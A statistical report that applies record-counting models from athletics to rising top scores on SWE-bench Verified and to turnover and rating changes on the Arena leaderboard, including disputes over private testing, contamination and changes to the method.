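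## Counting records: athletics and the top score on SWE-bench Verified

Repeated tests show how much an unchanged model's score can vary, but not whether new models are better than old ones. The top score can rise because new models are better or just because there have been more attempts. The record null, in which newcomers are no better on average than their predecessors, predicts how often more attempts alone would produce a new top score.

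### Records without progress

Suppose ten results arrive in random order. The tenth is a record if it is the best of the ten, and each of the ten is equally likely to be the best, so the probability is 1/10. *Extremes and Records* (2019) applies this argument to every position in a series. The nth result sets a record with probability 1/n, so the expected number of records after n results is

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n ≈ ln n + 0.58

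The first result always counts as a record. On average there are 2.9 records after 10 results, 5.2 after 100 and 7.5 after 1,000, so ten times as many attempts add only about 2.3 records.

The rule holds for any distribution of results, provided that ties are impossible and every order of the same results is equally likely (exchangeability). Competitors can differ in ability, as long as strong ones are no more common late in the series than early on, so a newcomer may set a record because it really is the best so far. "Chance" in the record null therefore includes random variation in who competes as well as measurement error.

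Krug explains in *Records in a changing world* that a record does not change the chance of a later record. The variance of the number of records among n results is therefore the sum of (1/k)(1 − 1/k) for k from 1 to n, which gives a standard deviation of 1.9 for 100 results. If results improve steadily, the chance of a record approaches a positive constant instead of zero.

A record count from one series can easily miss a real trend. *Records in stochastic processes* (Wergen, 2012) describes how climate researchers struggled to measure the effect of global warming on record temperatures at a single station in Philadelphia, even with more than 100 years of data. But across 202 European stations between 1975 and 2005, heat records were about 40 percent more frequent than they would be in a stable climate.

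### The best of twelve years

For athletics, Wergen notes, it is hard to find out how many attempts people made at an event, so the 1/n rule is difficult to apply. Gembris, Taylor and Suter (2007), in *Evolution of Athletic Records*, asked instead how good the best result of a period should be if athletes weren't improving. They treated each year's best result as an independent draw from a normal distribution that never changes. They took the mean μ and standard deviation σ from an earlier period and predicted the best result of the next N years as

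μ + σ[0.818 + 0.574 ln ln N + 0.349(ln ln N)²]

For running times, where lower is better, the second term is subtracted. When N is 12, the bracket equals 1.63, so the best of twelve years should be about 1.63 standard deviations better than the average yearly best.

Gembris and colleagues applied this method to 22 men's events at the German championships and used results from 1973–1984 to predict the best results of 1985–1996. In the 100 m, the annual best averaged 10.35 seconds with a standard deviation of 0.12. The predicted best was therefore 10.35 − 1.63 × 0.12, or 10.15 seconds, and the actual best was 10.16. In the 110 m hurdles, the predicted best was 13.58 seconds with a standard error of 0.11, but the actual best was 13.05, nearly five standard errors faster.

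They also used the world's best results in 19 events from 1980–1989 to predict 1990–1999. In the same two events, the verdicts were reversed. The world figures in the table are converted from average speeds.

| Series | Average annual best | Predicted best | Actual best | Standard errors better than predicted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| German 100 m | 10.35 s | 10.15 s | 10.16 s | −0.1 |
| German 110 m hurdles | 13.91 s | 13.58 s | 13.05 s | 4.8 |
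| World 100 m | 9.96 s | 9.91 s | 9.79 s | 6.2 |
| World 110 m hurdles | 13.10 s | 12.92 s | 12.91 s | 0.2 |

Only four events in the German championships fell clearly outside the predicted range. Results in the 110 m hurdles, the discus and the two race walks were all better than predicted. In the paper's table, 11 of the 19 world events were more than two standard errors from the prediction, although another passage gives ten. World results in the discus and hammer were worse than predicted, so a result outside the range isn't always an improvement. Wergen points out that almost no throwing records were set after urine tests could detect anabolic drugs.

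Gembris and colleagues conclude that performance truly improved in 20 to 50 percent of the world events. Scientific American's *Chance—Not Improved Skills—Explains Recent Record-Breaking in Sports* reports on an earlier study by the same group, which found true improvement in seven of 19 events.

The predicted ranges are probably too narrow, because they treat μ and σ as known when each is estimated from only 10 or 12 annual results. An original calculation that allows for this widens the standard errors by about 30 percent. The German hurdles result is then 3.7 standard errors better than predicted, which is still convincing. Eight world events are still more than two standard errors from their predictions, all of them better. The discus and hammer no longer stand out.

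Even a convincing improvement may not mean that anyone trained better. Germany reunified in 1990, in the middle of the second period, and athletes from the former East Germany dominated the race walks in the championships that followed. Lars Riedel, another former East German, dominated the discus for years. At least part of the improvement in these events came from a larger pool of athletes. A rule change can also make results worse, as when officials changed the javelin rules in the mid-1980s to keep the javelin from flying too far.

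### Thirteen new top scores in a year

The top score on SWE-bench Verified, a bug-fixing test, rose 13 times in 2025, according to Xu and colleagues. The dated scores in *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (2026) show when it rose.

| Date in 2025 | Entry | Top score (%) | Rise (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 January | Blackbox AI | 62.8 | at most 0.8 |
| 17 January | W&B Programmer | 64.6 | 1.8 |
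| 16 March | Augment Agent | 65.4 | 0.8 |
| 15 April | OpenHands | 65.8 | 0.4 |
| 30 April | Zencoder | 70.0 | 4.2 |
| 15 May | Refact Agent | 70.4 | 0.4 |
| 19 May | TRAE | 70.6 | 0.2 |
| 22 May | Claude 4 Opus with tools | 73.2 | 2.6 |
| 3 June | Refact Agent, Claude 4 Sonnet | 74.4 | 1.2 |
| 12 June | TRAE | 75.2 | 0.8 |
| 4 August | EPAM AI/Run, Claude 4 Sonnet | 76.8 | 1.6 |
| 28 September | TRAE, Doubao-Seed-Code | 78.8 | 2.0 |
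| 5 December | Sonar, Claude Opus 4.5 | 79.2 | 0.4 |

The list of dated scores is incomplete for 2024, so it doesn't give the size of the first rise. Xu and colleagues found that seven of the 13 rises were smaller than 0.9 points. Only six of the other twelve were that small, so the first must have been as well.

The following calculations are original. If the 173 entries on the leaderboard as of February 2026 were exchangeable, we would expect about 5.7 records over the leaderboard's whole history, with a standard deviation of 2.0. It had 13 in 2025 alone, more than three standard deviations above that number. We would expect 13 records only after about 250,000 exchangeable entries.

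The comparison is even more lopsided for 2025 on its own, since the year's entries also had to beat everything from 2024. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) puts the number of entries in 2024 at about 41. Treating all 132 later entries as if they arrived in 2025, the expected number of new records is

1/42 + 1/43 + … + 1/173 ≈ 1.4

Under the null model, the probability of 13 or more records is below one in 100 million, so the model fits badly. Newer entries must have tended to score higher than older ones.

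Most of the records came early in the year. By 17 July, the leaderboard had 99 entries and the top score had risen ten times, compared with about 0.9 rises expected by chance. The next 74 entries set three records, compared with 0.6 expected by chance. Chance would produce three or more about 2 percent of the time, so the second half of the year alone is much weaker evidence of improvement than the first.

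### A clear rise made of unclear steps

The median rise in 2025 was 0.8 points, slightly less than the estimated 0.9-point inflation of the top score. A team that takes first place by 0.4 points has solved two more tasks than the previous leader, which is weak evidence that its system is better.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, tested how many places in the ranking the data can support. They compared entries with McNemar's test, which uses only the tasks that one entry solved and the other didn't. If two entries are equally good, either is equally likely to be the one that solved each of these tasks. Among the top thirty entries, none of the 29 pairs of neighbours differed significantly. The typical pair had different results on 61 tasks, but their total scores differed by only one task.

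With 61 disagreements, the difference between two equally good entries has a standard deviation of √61, or about 8 tasks. A lead must be around 16 tasks, or just over 3 percentage points, to be significant. If successive leaders disagreed about as often, only one of the 13 rises was significant, the jump from 65.8 to 70.0 percent in April.

Small steps can still add up to a difference too large to be due to chance. Liu and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between any neighbours in the top thirty, but they did find one in 194 of the 435 possible pairs, or 41 after correcting for the number of tests. The record holder in December 2025 solved 82 more tasks than the one in January. Even if their results differed on 150 tasks, that gap would be more than six standard errors.

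Records are still more frequent than the null model predicts if we leave out the doubtful ones and count only the six of 13 rises that were larger than 0.9 points. The model predicts 1.4 records of any size, so it predicts fewer than 1.4 this large, and it puts the probability of six or more below half a percent. We can therefore be confident that scores rose during 2025 without being confident that any particular new leader was better than the previous one.

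### Ties and connected entries

The 1/n rule assumes no ties, but scores on 500 tasks can only change in steps of 0.2 points. The table counts an entry only if it beat the previous best. Counting ties for first place would add at least three, at 65.4, 76.8 and 79.2 percent. Rounding makes strict records rarer, so the count of 13 is conservative. Wergen found this effect in American temperature data recorded in whole degrees, where rounding could even hide the effect of warming.

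Entries also differ in purpose. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) found that several entries from August 2025 came from one simple agent, mini-SWE-agent, tested with different models. Many of these had little chance of taking first place, so including them makes the expected number of records slightly too high, which also favors the null model. Using the 134 entries that Liu and colleagues analysed lowers the expected number for 2025 from 1.4 to 1.2.

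A more serious problem is that successive results may not be independent, because teams copy and build on each other's work. Suppose each result equals the previous one plus a random step that is as likely to be down as up. Such a series has no tendency to improve, but Wergen gives the expected number of records in n steps as about √(4n/π), counting the starting point. For 132 steps that is about 13 records, or 12 new highs, which is almost exactly the number in 2025.

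The scores rule out this explanation, though the number of records alone can't. The top score was 70.6 percent on 19 May, an entry the next day scored 46.8 percent, and two days later another scored 73.2 percent. If changes of that size accumulated, the scores would soon have gone below 0 or above 100 percent.

Krug shows that records also become more frequent if the spread of results widens while the average stays the same. This doesn't fit the data either, because most of the 2025 entries in the dated list scored above 60 percent and none of the 2024 entries did. When all the scores are available, comparing them directly is better than counting records, which ignores every entry that didn't take first place.

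### Attempts that nobody published

A team can test its agent many times in private and submit only the best result. If every team does this to the same extent, the expected number of records doesn't change. For example, if each published score is the best of ten private tries, all the scores are higher, but each is still equally likely to be the best so far, so the 1/n rule still applies.

Private attempts do matter if teams make more of them over time. Krug describes a model in which a batch of new attempts arrives at each step. The probability that the batch contains a record is its share of all attempts so far:

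P = attempts in the new batch / all attempts to date

The statistician Yang developed this model for Olympic records, reasoning that a growing population supplies more athletes. Yang estimated that the population grew about 8 percent between Games, which would give each Games about a 7 percent chance of a record in an event. Olympic records were set more often than this population growth could explain.

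If each of the 41 early entries on SWE-bench Verified took one try and each of the 132 later entries was the best of ten, the first later entry would have a 10/51 chance of setting a record instead of 1/42. The expected number of records in 2025 would rise from 1.4 to 3.4, or to 4.9 with 100 tries per later entry. More tries can't raise it above 5.5, because the early entries matter less and less as tries increase, until the later ones are effectively competing only with each other.

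Producing 13 records would require each entry during the year to have about 11 percent more tries than the one before. The last entry would need hundreds of thousands of times as many tries as the first.

Teams might also publish only when they beat the current leader. The published list would then contain far too many records for its length, and the expected number of records would depend on all attempts, including unpublished ones. If there were 41 attempts before 2025, it would take about 18 million during the year to expect 13 new records. Each attempt means running an agent on up to 500 tasks, so selective publication is not a realistic explanation.

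Private attempts are a better explanation for individual rises in the top score. Bjarnason and colleagues found that an agent's score typically has a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. With that much variation, the best of ten runs would be about 2.3 points above the agent's average, and 11 of the 13 rises in 2025 were smaller than that. A team could have taken first place by submitting the best of ten private runs, even with a system no better than the leader's.

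### What the higher scores measure

Even a record that isn't due to chance may come from a better agent program rather than a better model. Liu and colleagues found that the scores of entries using Claude 3.5 Sonnet with nine different programs spanned almost 30 points. In May 2025, an entry using Claude 4 Sonnet with basic tools scored 72.4 percent. Other teams' programs later set records of 74.4 and 76.8 percent with the same model. Some of that gain may be luck, but none of it shows that the model itself improved.

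Teams can also tune an agent to the benchmark, which raises its score without improving its other software work as much. SWE-bench's Bash Only leaderboard runs every model with mini-SWE-agent, and its maintainers say they don't adjust the setup to reach higher scores. The best result there in February 2026 was 76.8 percent, 2.4 points below the top score on the main leaderboard. Elaborate agent programs therefore can't account for most of the 16-point rise during 2025.

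Using a fixed agent doesn't help if the models have already seen the answers. Moen (2026) reports in *OpenAI Abandons SWE-bench Verified After Finding 59% of Failed Tests Were Flawed* that OpenAI found evidence that all the major frontier models, including its own GPT-5.2, had been trained on benchmark solutions. OpenAI concluded that higher scores no longer reflected meaningful gains in real-world software development. Training on the solutions would produce the same run of records as a real improvement in ability, so counting records could not distinguish the two.

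Liu and colleagues looked for signs of contamination by checking whether the top ten entries did better on older tasks, which models have had more time to learn from. They found no detectable difference. But all 500 tasks were public by August 2024, and a model trained in 2025 could have seen the newest as easily as the oldest, so the result is only weak evidence against contamination.

Errors in the benchmark can also make progress look slower than it is. *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, published by OpenAI in February 2026, describes an audit of 27.6 percent of the tasks, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4 percent of the audited tasks had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, and a model that failed all of them could score at most 83.6 percent. Better models might then set few new records because scores had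 little room to rise.

That limit isn't strict, because a flawed test may accept some correct solutions and reject others. Liu and colleagues found only 51 tasks that none of the top ten entries solved, so the top ten together solved at least 31 of the 82 flawed tasks. An entry that solved a flawed task may have happened to write its solution in a way the test accepts, or its model may have seen the expected answer in training. In either case, the extra points would be weak evidence of how well it fixes bugs.

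## Turnover on the Arena leaderboard: new models, old models and rule changes

Arena has no fixed set of answers for a model to learn, and it lists hundreds of old models beside new ones. Comparing two dated editions of its leaderboard can therefore show whether a model lost its place because a stronger one arrived, new votes revised an old rating, or the organisers changed something.

### How quickly the leaders change

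Smith, writing for the website Aigazine, reports an analysis of every leading model since mid-2023 and credits it to Arena. The average leader now stays first for about 35 days. Most leave the top five within five months and the top ten after about seven. The article doesn't explain the method, so these figures are best treated as rough. Epoch AI's capability index shows similar turnover. Its leader has changed 17 times since February 2024, with a median stay in first place of about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

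The average stay in first place is the length of the period divided by the number of stays, so an average of 35 days means about ten changes a year. The average doesn't show what caused those changes. Singh and colleagues report that in November 2024 an experimental Gemini model took first place on the 14th, a new ChatGPT-4o took it on the 20th, and another Gemini model took it back on the 21st. They argue that one company could hardly take first place twice in a week without testing several versions at once.

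The figure also depends on what counts as one model. According to a report in the newsletter Ben's Bites, versions of GPT-4 led Arena from about 10 May 2023 until Claude 3 Opus overtook them. That happened in late March 2024 (Willison, 2024). That is one stay of more than ten months at the top if all the versions count as one model, or several shorter stays if each version counts separately.

The meaning of first place has changed too. In October 2025, four models shared first place on LMArena's *Leaderboard Overview*, while the 2026 lists number the models strictly by score. If Arena instead gave each model the best place in its rank spread, at least six models would have shared first place in early September 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 (High), the version set to reason at length, would have fallen from joint first to third by late November, instead of from second to eighth.

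Turnover can be counted directly from four top tens, dated October 2025, 8 April 2026 (from MUFG's *ArenaAI global ranking of top 40 AI language models* (2026)), early September and late November. None of the ten October models was still in the top ten in April. Eight of the April models had gone by September, and six of the September models had gone by November. The four lists contain 34 different names, so turnover is 3.4, and the average flux is 0.8. These numbers depend on the dates of the lists, which are between eleven weeks and about six months apart.

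All 24 later entries to the top ten were models that had joined Arena since the previous list. If a fixed group of similar models had been trading places by luck, some older models should have returned.

Anthropic, Google and Meta held all ten places in both September and November, so the flux was zero when counted by developer, though not when counted by model.

### September to November 2026

For a model that stays on the list, the change in rank has three parts:

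change in rank = new models above it − removed models that were above it + net places lost to old models

In the weekly digest from 凤凰网, Claude Opus 4.6 (High) was second in early September with 1505 points and eighth in the 16–22 November edition with 1503. Six new models ranked above it in November, which accounts for the whole six-place drop: Gemini 4 Carbon, Argon and Neon, Muse Wonder, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2. The only older model above it, Claude Fable 5, had already been ahead in September.

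The leaderboard page of Arena (2026), dated 22 November, ranks the model seventh, also with 1503 points. Fable 5.2 is one point behind it on that page, while the digest gives both models 1503 points and lists Fable 5.2 first. Several other ratings also differ by a point between the two pages. On Arena's page the model drops five places, and new models still account for the whole drop.

Qwen 3.8 Max gained four points over the same period, from 1480 to 1484, but fell from 22nd to 26th. At least eight new models had entered above it: the six already named, Muse Spark 1.3 and Gemini 4 Hydrogen. These alone would have pushed it to 30th. It must have made up at least four places because it overtook older models or some of them left the list, as Claude Opus 4.8 (High) did that week. Its position relative to the older models therefore improved, even though its overall rank fell.

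The digest gives ratings, intervals and vote counts for seven models in both editions. The table adds an original calculation of how far each rating should typically move if the model did not change. The calculation uses the rule for a leaderboard that keeps all its votes, where the variance of a revision is the earlier variance minus the later one. It also assumes that variance is inversely proportional to the number of votes.

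| Model | Rating in September | Rating in November | Typical revision if unchanged (points) | Rank in September | Rank in November |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1507 | 1504 | 1.6 | 1 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (High) | 1505 | 1503 | 0.8 | 2 | 8 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | 1504 | 1503 | 5.2 | 3 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (High) | 1502 | 1501 | 0.5 | 4 | 10 |
| Kimi K3 (Max) | 1489 | 1488 | 2.0 | 12 | 22 |
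| GLM 5.3 (Max) | 1482 | 1482 | 3.2 | 20 | 30 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 1480 | 1484 | 2.5 | 22 | 26 |

GLM 5.3 fell ten places without losing a point. The first four models in the table are still in the same order.

Taken together, the seven revisions are slightly larger than the constant-skill null predicts. Allowing for rounding, chance would produce revisions this large about 6 percent of the time. But five of the seven ratings fell, which suggests that the whole scale moved. If we let all seven shift by the same amount, the best estimate is a drop of about 1.3 points, and the remaining differences are no larger than chance would usually produce. A common shift can't change the order of the models. It may come from the old reference model that fixes Arena's scale, since any change in how that model compares with the leaders moves all their ratings together.

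Adding stronger models to the leaderboard doesn't in itself lower older models' ratings. Under Bradley-Terry, a loss to a much stronger opponent is expected, so an older model's rating falls only if it loses more often than the rating gap predicts.

Eight of September's top-ten models were still in Arena's top 15 in November, and some of them changed order. Gemini 3.8 Flash rose from 1494 to 1498 and passed three others, while Muse Spark 1.2 fell from 1499 to 1493 and lost three places within the group. Both had few votes in September, about 5,100 and 3,200 respectively, and intervals of about 10 points either way. Every change of order within the group involved at least one of these two models, so the changes were most likely corrections of early measurement error.

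### What the new top score means

In September, Claude Fable 5 led Opus 4.6 (High) by two points. Their intervals of ±5 and ±4 correspond to standard errors of about 2.6 and 2.0, which give the lead a standard error of about 3.3. The lead was therefore about 0.6 standard errors, far too small to show that Claude Fable 5 was better.

The top score then rose by 20 points, from 1507 to 1527. A 20-point advantage gives an expected result of

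1 / (1 + 10^(−20/400)) ≈ 0.53

so the new leader should win 53 percent of its votes against a model at the old top score, if we count ties as half. Most visitors would find it hard to notice this from a few conversations.

The rise is small, but it is more than noise. Comparing models within the November edition avoids any shift in the scale between editions. In that edition, Gemini 4 Carbon led Fable 5 by 23 points, about 4.2 standard errors. Carbon had only 4,262 votes and was the highest of hundreds of scores, so the winner's curse may have inflated its rating. But Gemini 4 Argon, in second place with 27,193 votes, also led Fable 5, by 16 points or about 4.9 standard errors. We can't yet say which of the two Gemini models was better, because the 7 points between them are only about 1.2 standard errors.

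Turnover is a poor guide to when the top score rose. Cherry Studio's *Model Rankings* (2026), a copy of Arena's list from 11 February, ranks claude-opus-4-6-thinking first with 1505 points. This appears to be the entry later called Claude Opus 4.6 (High), which still had 1505 in September, so the scale had barely changed.

| | 11 February | Early September | Late November |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
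| Rating of first place | 1505 | 1507 | 1527 |
| Rating of seventh place | 1467 | 1494 | 1503 |

The top score rose only two points in almost seven months, although most of the models in the top ten changed. The newcomers were mostly catching up with the leader. They were clearly better than the models they pushed down, since the seventh-place score rose 27 points. The top score then rose 20 points in eleven weeks.

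The best models may have kept improving during the flat period on Arena. Epoch AI gives Claude Fable 5 a capability index of 161.0 and Claude Opus 4.6 an index of 155.6, though their intervals overlap. Visitors' votes may not reflect improvements on hard tasks that few visitors try.

### What the displacement and replacement model would see

The displacement and replacement model is simple enough to try on the September and November top tens. In this model, competitors jump to random places at rate τ, and newcomers replace existing competitors at rate ν.

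Six new names entered ten places in eleven weeks, which is 0.055 per place per week. Suppose nobody returned to the list or entered and left again in between. The weekly flux F and the turnover rate ȯ are then both 0.055. When the rates are small, the model's two equations are approximately

F = ν + (1 − p)τ and ȯ = ν(ν + τ)/(ν + pτ)

where p is the fraction of the pool that appears on the list. Setting the right-hand sides equal and multiplying out leaves

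p(1 − p)τ² = 0

So τ must be zero and ν must be 0.055. In this fit, all of the movement comes from replacement, at a rate that would replace the model in each place about once every 18 weeks.

This matches the observation that new models caused almost all the turnover, but the turnover model's mechanism is wrong for Arena. A newcomer there enters at its own level and pushes every model below it down one place, rather than eliminating a single competitor. Four of the six models that left the top ten were still in the top 15 in November. The turnover model would also keep Opus 4.6 (High) at the same rank until something replaced it, but on Arena, Opus moved down as each stronger model arrived.

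A fitted ν also does not show that the entrants were better. If Arena had withdrawn six of the September top ten and replaced them with exact copies under new names, the flux, turnover rate and fitted ν would all have been the same, even though nothing had improved.

To test whether new entrants are better, we need the record null, which assumes that all models are exchangeable. Under this null, we would expect the newest k of the 427 models on Arena's November list to hold 10k/427 of the top ten places. We would therefore expect new models to hold six places only if there were about 256 of them. Arena's changelog names only 12 additions to the text leaderboard between 7 September and 26 October, which covers seven of the eleven weeks. Even if it missed several, the number of new models would be far below 256, so the null fits badly.

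But this test is easy to pass, because the 427 models include small ones from 2023. The ratings are better evidence, since they compare the newcomers directly with the previous leaders.

### Private tests before release

Arena lets developers test unreleased models under assumed names. Singh and colleagues investigated how this and other policies affected the leaderboard between January 2024 and April 2025. They combined records of about two million battles, covering 243 models from 42 developers, with 5,800 battles they collected from the site themselves. They used this smaller sample to identify private models, partly by seeing which developer each model belonged to.

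"The Leaderboard Illusion" counted 27 private models from Meta before Llama 4's release, plus another 16 on the leaderboard for images. It also counted 10 from Google and found none from academic labs. A developer could test several variants and publish only the best-scoring one, whose score is likely to be too high because of the winner's curse.

LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as the system could handle. It had tested nine unreleased models in 2025 for Cohere, where several of the researchers worked. Both sides could be right, because smaller developers may have had the same formal access but not known how heavily others used it.

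The larger dispute is over how much private testing raises a score. Singh and colleagues report simulated gains of about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. LMArena objected that the gain depended entirely on a variance the researchers had chosen, and estimated a gain of about 11 points for 50 tests with 3,000 votes.

A calculation made for this report suggests that the two sides measured different things. The best of 50 equally good variants should score about 2.25 standard errors above their true level. In September 2026, a model with 2,906 votes had an interval of ±11 points, or a standard error of 5.6, so the expected gain from luck alone is about 13 points. LMArena's 11 points is close to that. A gain of 100 points from 10 variants would require their scores to have a standard deviation of 65 points. With this many votes, most of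 that spread would have to come from real differences between the variants.

Score differences between versions of a model can reflect real differences in performance. Singh and colleagues submitted two versions of Aya-Vision-32B, each better on some benchmarks, and they scored 1097 and 1059, with nine other models between them. The gap is about 2.2 standard errors, so it probably reflects more than luck. LMArena thinks it is good if testing helps a developer find its best model. This is reasonable if the best model for Arena's visitors is also best for other users, and if the developer releases the version it tested. Willison notes that the Llama 4 version on the leaderboard was not the one Meta released.

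The two sides also disagreed about the identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B. One copy scored 1069. LMArena gives the other's score as 1054, not 1052, and attributes the difference to ordinary statistical noise. LMArena is right, because with either figure the gap is only about one standard error of the difference. But a developer can exploit this noise by submitting two identical copies and publishing the better score. When each score has a standard error of about 11 points, this adds 6 points on average.

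LMArena also says that new votes after release quickly remove any selection bias. If the old votes still count, the bias shrinks only in proportion to their share of the total. An 11-point gain after 3,000 votes would still be 6.6 points after 2,000 new votes, and about 1 point after 27,000. LMArena proposed 2,000 new votes as the threshold for removing a "provisional" label when a developer had tested more than ten models. Since September 2025, Arena has marked models it tested anonymously as "preliminary" until they have enough votes from after their release.

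### Who gets the data and which models stay

Developers learn from Arena's prompts as well as its scores. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4 percent of the data and Google 19.2 percent. A single model from either company took part in up to 34 percent of a day's battles, while Reka, a small developer, peaked at 3.3 percent. LMArena said that it shows the best models more often to improve visitors' experience, and that large companies have more of them.

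LMArena and the paper disagree about open models' share of the data mostly because they define "open" differently. LMArena objected to a claim that open models received only 8.8 percent of the data and said the correct share was 40.9 percent. The paper gives 8.9 percent for fully open-source models and 29.7 percent for models whose weights are public but whose licences or training data are not fully open, a total of 38.6 percent.

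Singh and colleagues tested whether Arena data would help a developer by training three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model that differed only in how much of their training data came from Arena. They compared each version with Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard and tested its general knowledge on MMLU.

| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
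| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled without any improvement on MMLU. LMArena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed test without human votes, so the result doesn't show a gain on the live leaderboard. Singh and colleagues point out that the two rankings are 98.6 percent correlated. But that correlation is measured across different models, so it doesn't guarantee that training one model to do better on ArenaHard will raise its human rating by as much. The experiment does show that a model can get better at Arena-style prompts without becoming more knowledgeable.

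Live prompts are also partly predictable. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3 percent of their December 2024 prompts reappeared word for word in January. In July 2025, Arena began to limit how often the most frequent prompts count, which removed about 10 percent of votes.

Removing old models can change the order of those that remain. Singh and colleagues showed this in a simulation with four models, A to D, and two kinds of task. B beat D in 90 percent of battles on the first kind but only 20 percent on the second. The first thousand battles were mostly of the first kind and the next thousand mostly of the second. Removing D halfway through let B keep its early wins against D and avoid the later losses. B and C ended up ranked too high, and A and D too low.

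Arena's prompts changed over the period. The non-English share rose from 23.9 percent in April 2023 to 43.5 percent in January 2025. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* reports a substantial increase in hard and coding prompts after April 2025. It also found fewer prompts that tested instruction following, but only because Arena had begun labelling them more strictly.

Singh and colleagues found that 80 percent of proprietary models and almost 90 percent of open ones had been retired or had nearly stopped appearing. LMArena didn't contest this in its reply and promised to mark retired models clearly. Singh and colleagues' simulation shows that removing models can distort a ranking, but it doesn't show how much removals distorted Arena's. The four models in the simulation had much more uneven strengths than most real models probably do.

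### Changes to the method

Arena's changelog records several changes to the text leaderboard that could move a rating without any change in the model.

| Date | Change |
| --- | --- |
| July 2025 | Filters for repeated prompts and for prompts that try to reveal a model's name |
| September 2025 | Filter for users with unusual voting patterns |
| January 2026 | New data pipeline that applies the filters more consistently |
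| May 2026 | Votes from battles that begin inside ordinary chats |

Arena says that the January change had little effect on the rankings overall but could move models with few votes more. In May, Arena began to count votes from a new source. It had been turning 10 percent of its ordinary chats into battles between two random models. These battles tend to involve longer and harder prompts. Their votes were also biased toward the answer on the left and toward models from the same developer as the earlier answers in the chat.

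Arena corrected for both by adding terms to the Bradley-Terry model. In simplified form, with model A on the left,

log-odds that A wins = θ_A − θ_B + β₁D + β₂G

D is 1 if the battle began inside a chat and 0 otherwise. G shows which model, if either, shares a developer with the earlier answers. The fit estimates β₁ and β₂ along with the strengths θ, so that an advantage from position or from the earlier chat doesn't count as strength. Position bias would mostly cancel out if Arena assigned sides at random, but bias from the earlier chat would still favor developers whose models people often chat with, so it is more important to correct.

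Over the following month, Arena also added old votes of this kind from March to May. A reader comparing two editions from that spring could easily have mistaken the effect for a change in the models. In July 2026, Arena limited Claude Fable 5's ratings on four other leaderboards to votes from 1 July onward, which could change its scores there even if visitors' opinions stayed the same.

The changelog lists no change to the text leaderboard's method between early September and 26 October, which fits the small revisions in the seven models' ratings. It does list two changes to the agent leaderboard. In October, Arena redefined its measure of how reliably models use the command line and reported that many models had shifted.

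### Hosted models that change without notice

OpenAI updated chatgpt-4o-latest in March 2025 without changing its name, and Willison reports that the new version reached second place on Arena. Arena now lists that version with its date, 20250326, so the update counts as a new entrant rather than an improvement in an old model.

This works only if Arena knows about the update. *Arena AI Model ELO History*, a chart built from Arena's daily data, tracks each developer's highest-rated main model to reveal hidden changes. It treats a decline between releases as degradation. By that standard, the first four models in the September list all got worse by November, though a small shift in the whole scale explains the declines better. According to the chart, Arena also tests models through developers' programming interfaces, which may not behave like their consumer chat products.

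Published ratings are slow to reflect a real decline because old votes still count. Opus 4.6 (High) had 72,099 votes in September and 84,188 in November, so new votes made up only 14 percent of the November total. If the model had suddenly become 30 points worse in September, its published rating would have fallen by about 4 points by November.

Its actual fall was 2 points. If the rating is treated as a simple average, the 12,089 new votes must have averaged about 1491, which is 14 points below the September rating. The new votes have a standard error of about 5 points, and rounding in the two published ratings could account for up to 6.5 more. Allowing for the common shift of 1.3 points reduces the gap to about 5 points, or roughly one standard error, so these votes are not good evidence that Anthropic changed the model. If the new votes were fitted separately, a real 30-point decline would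 show up as a drop of about six standard errors.
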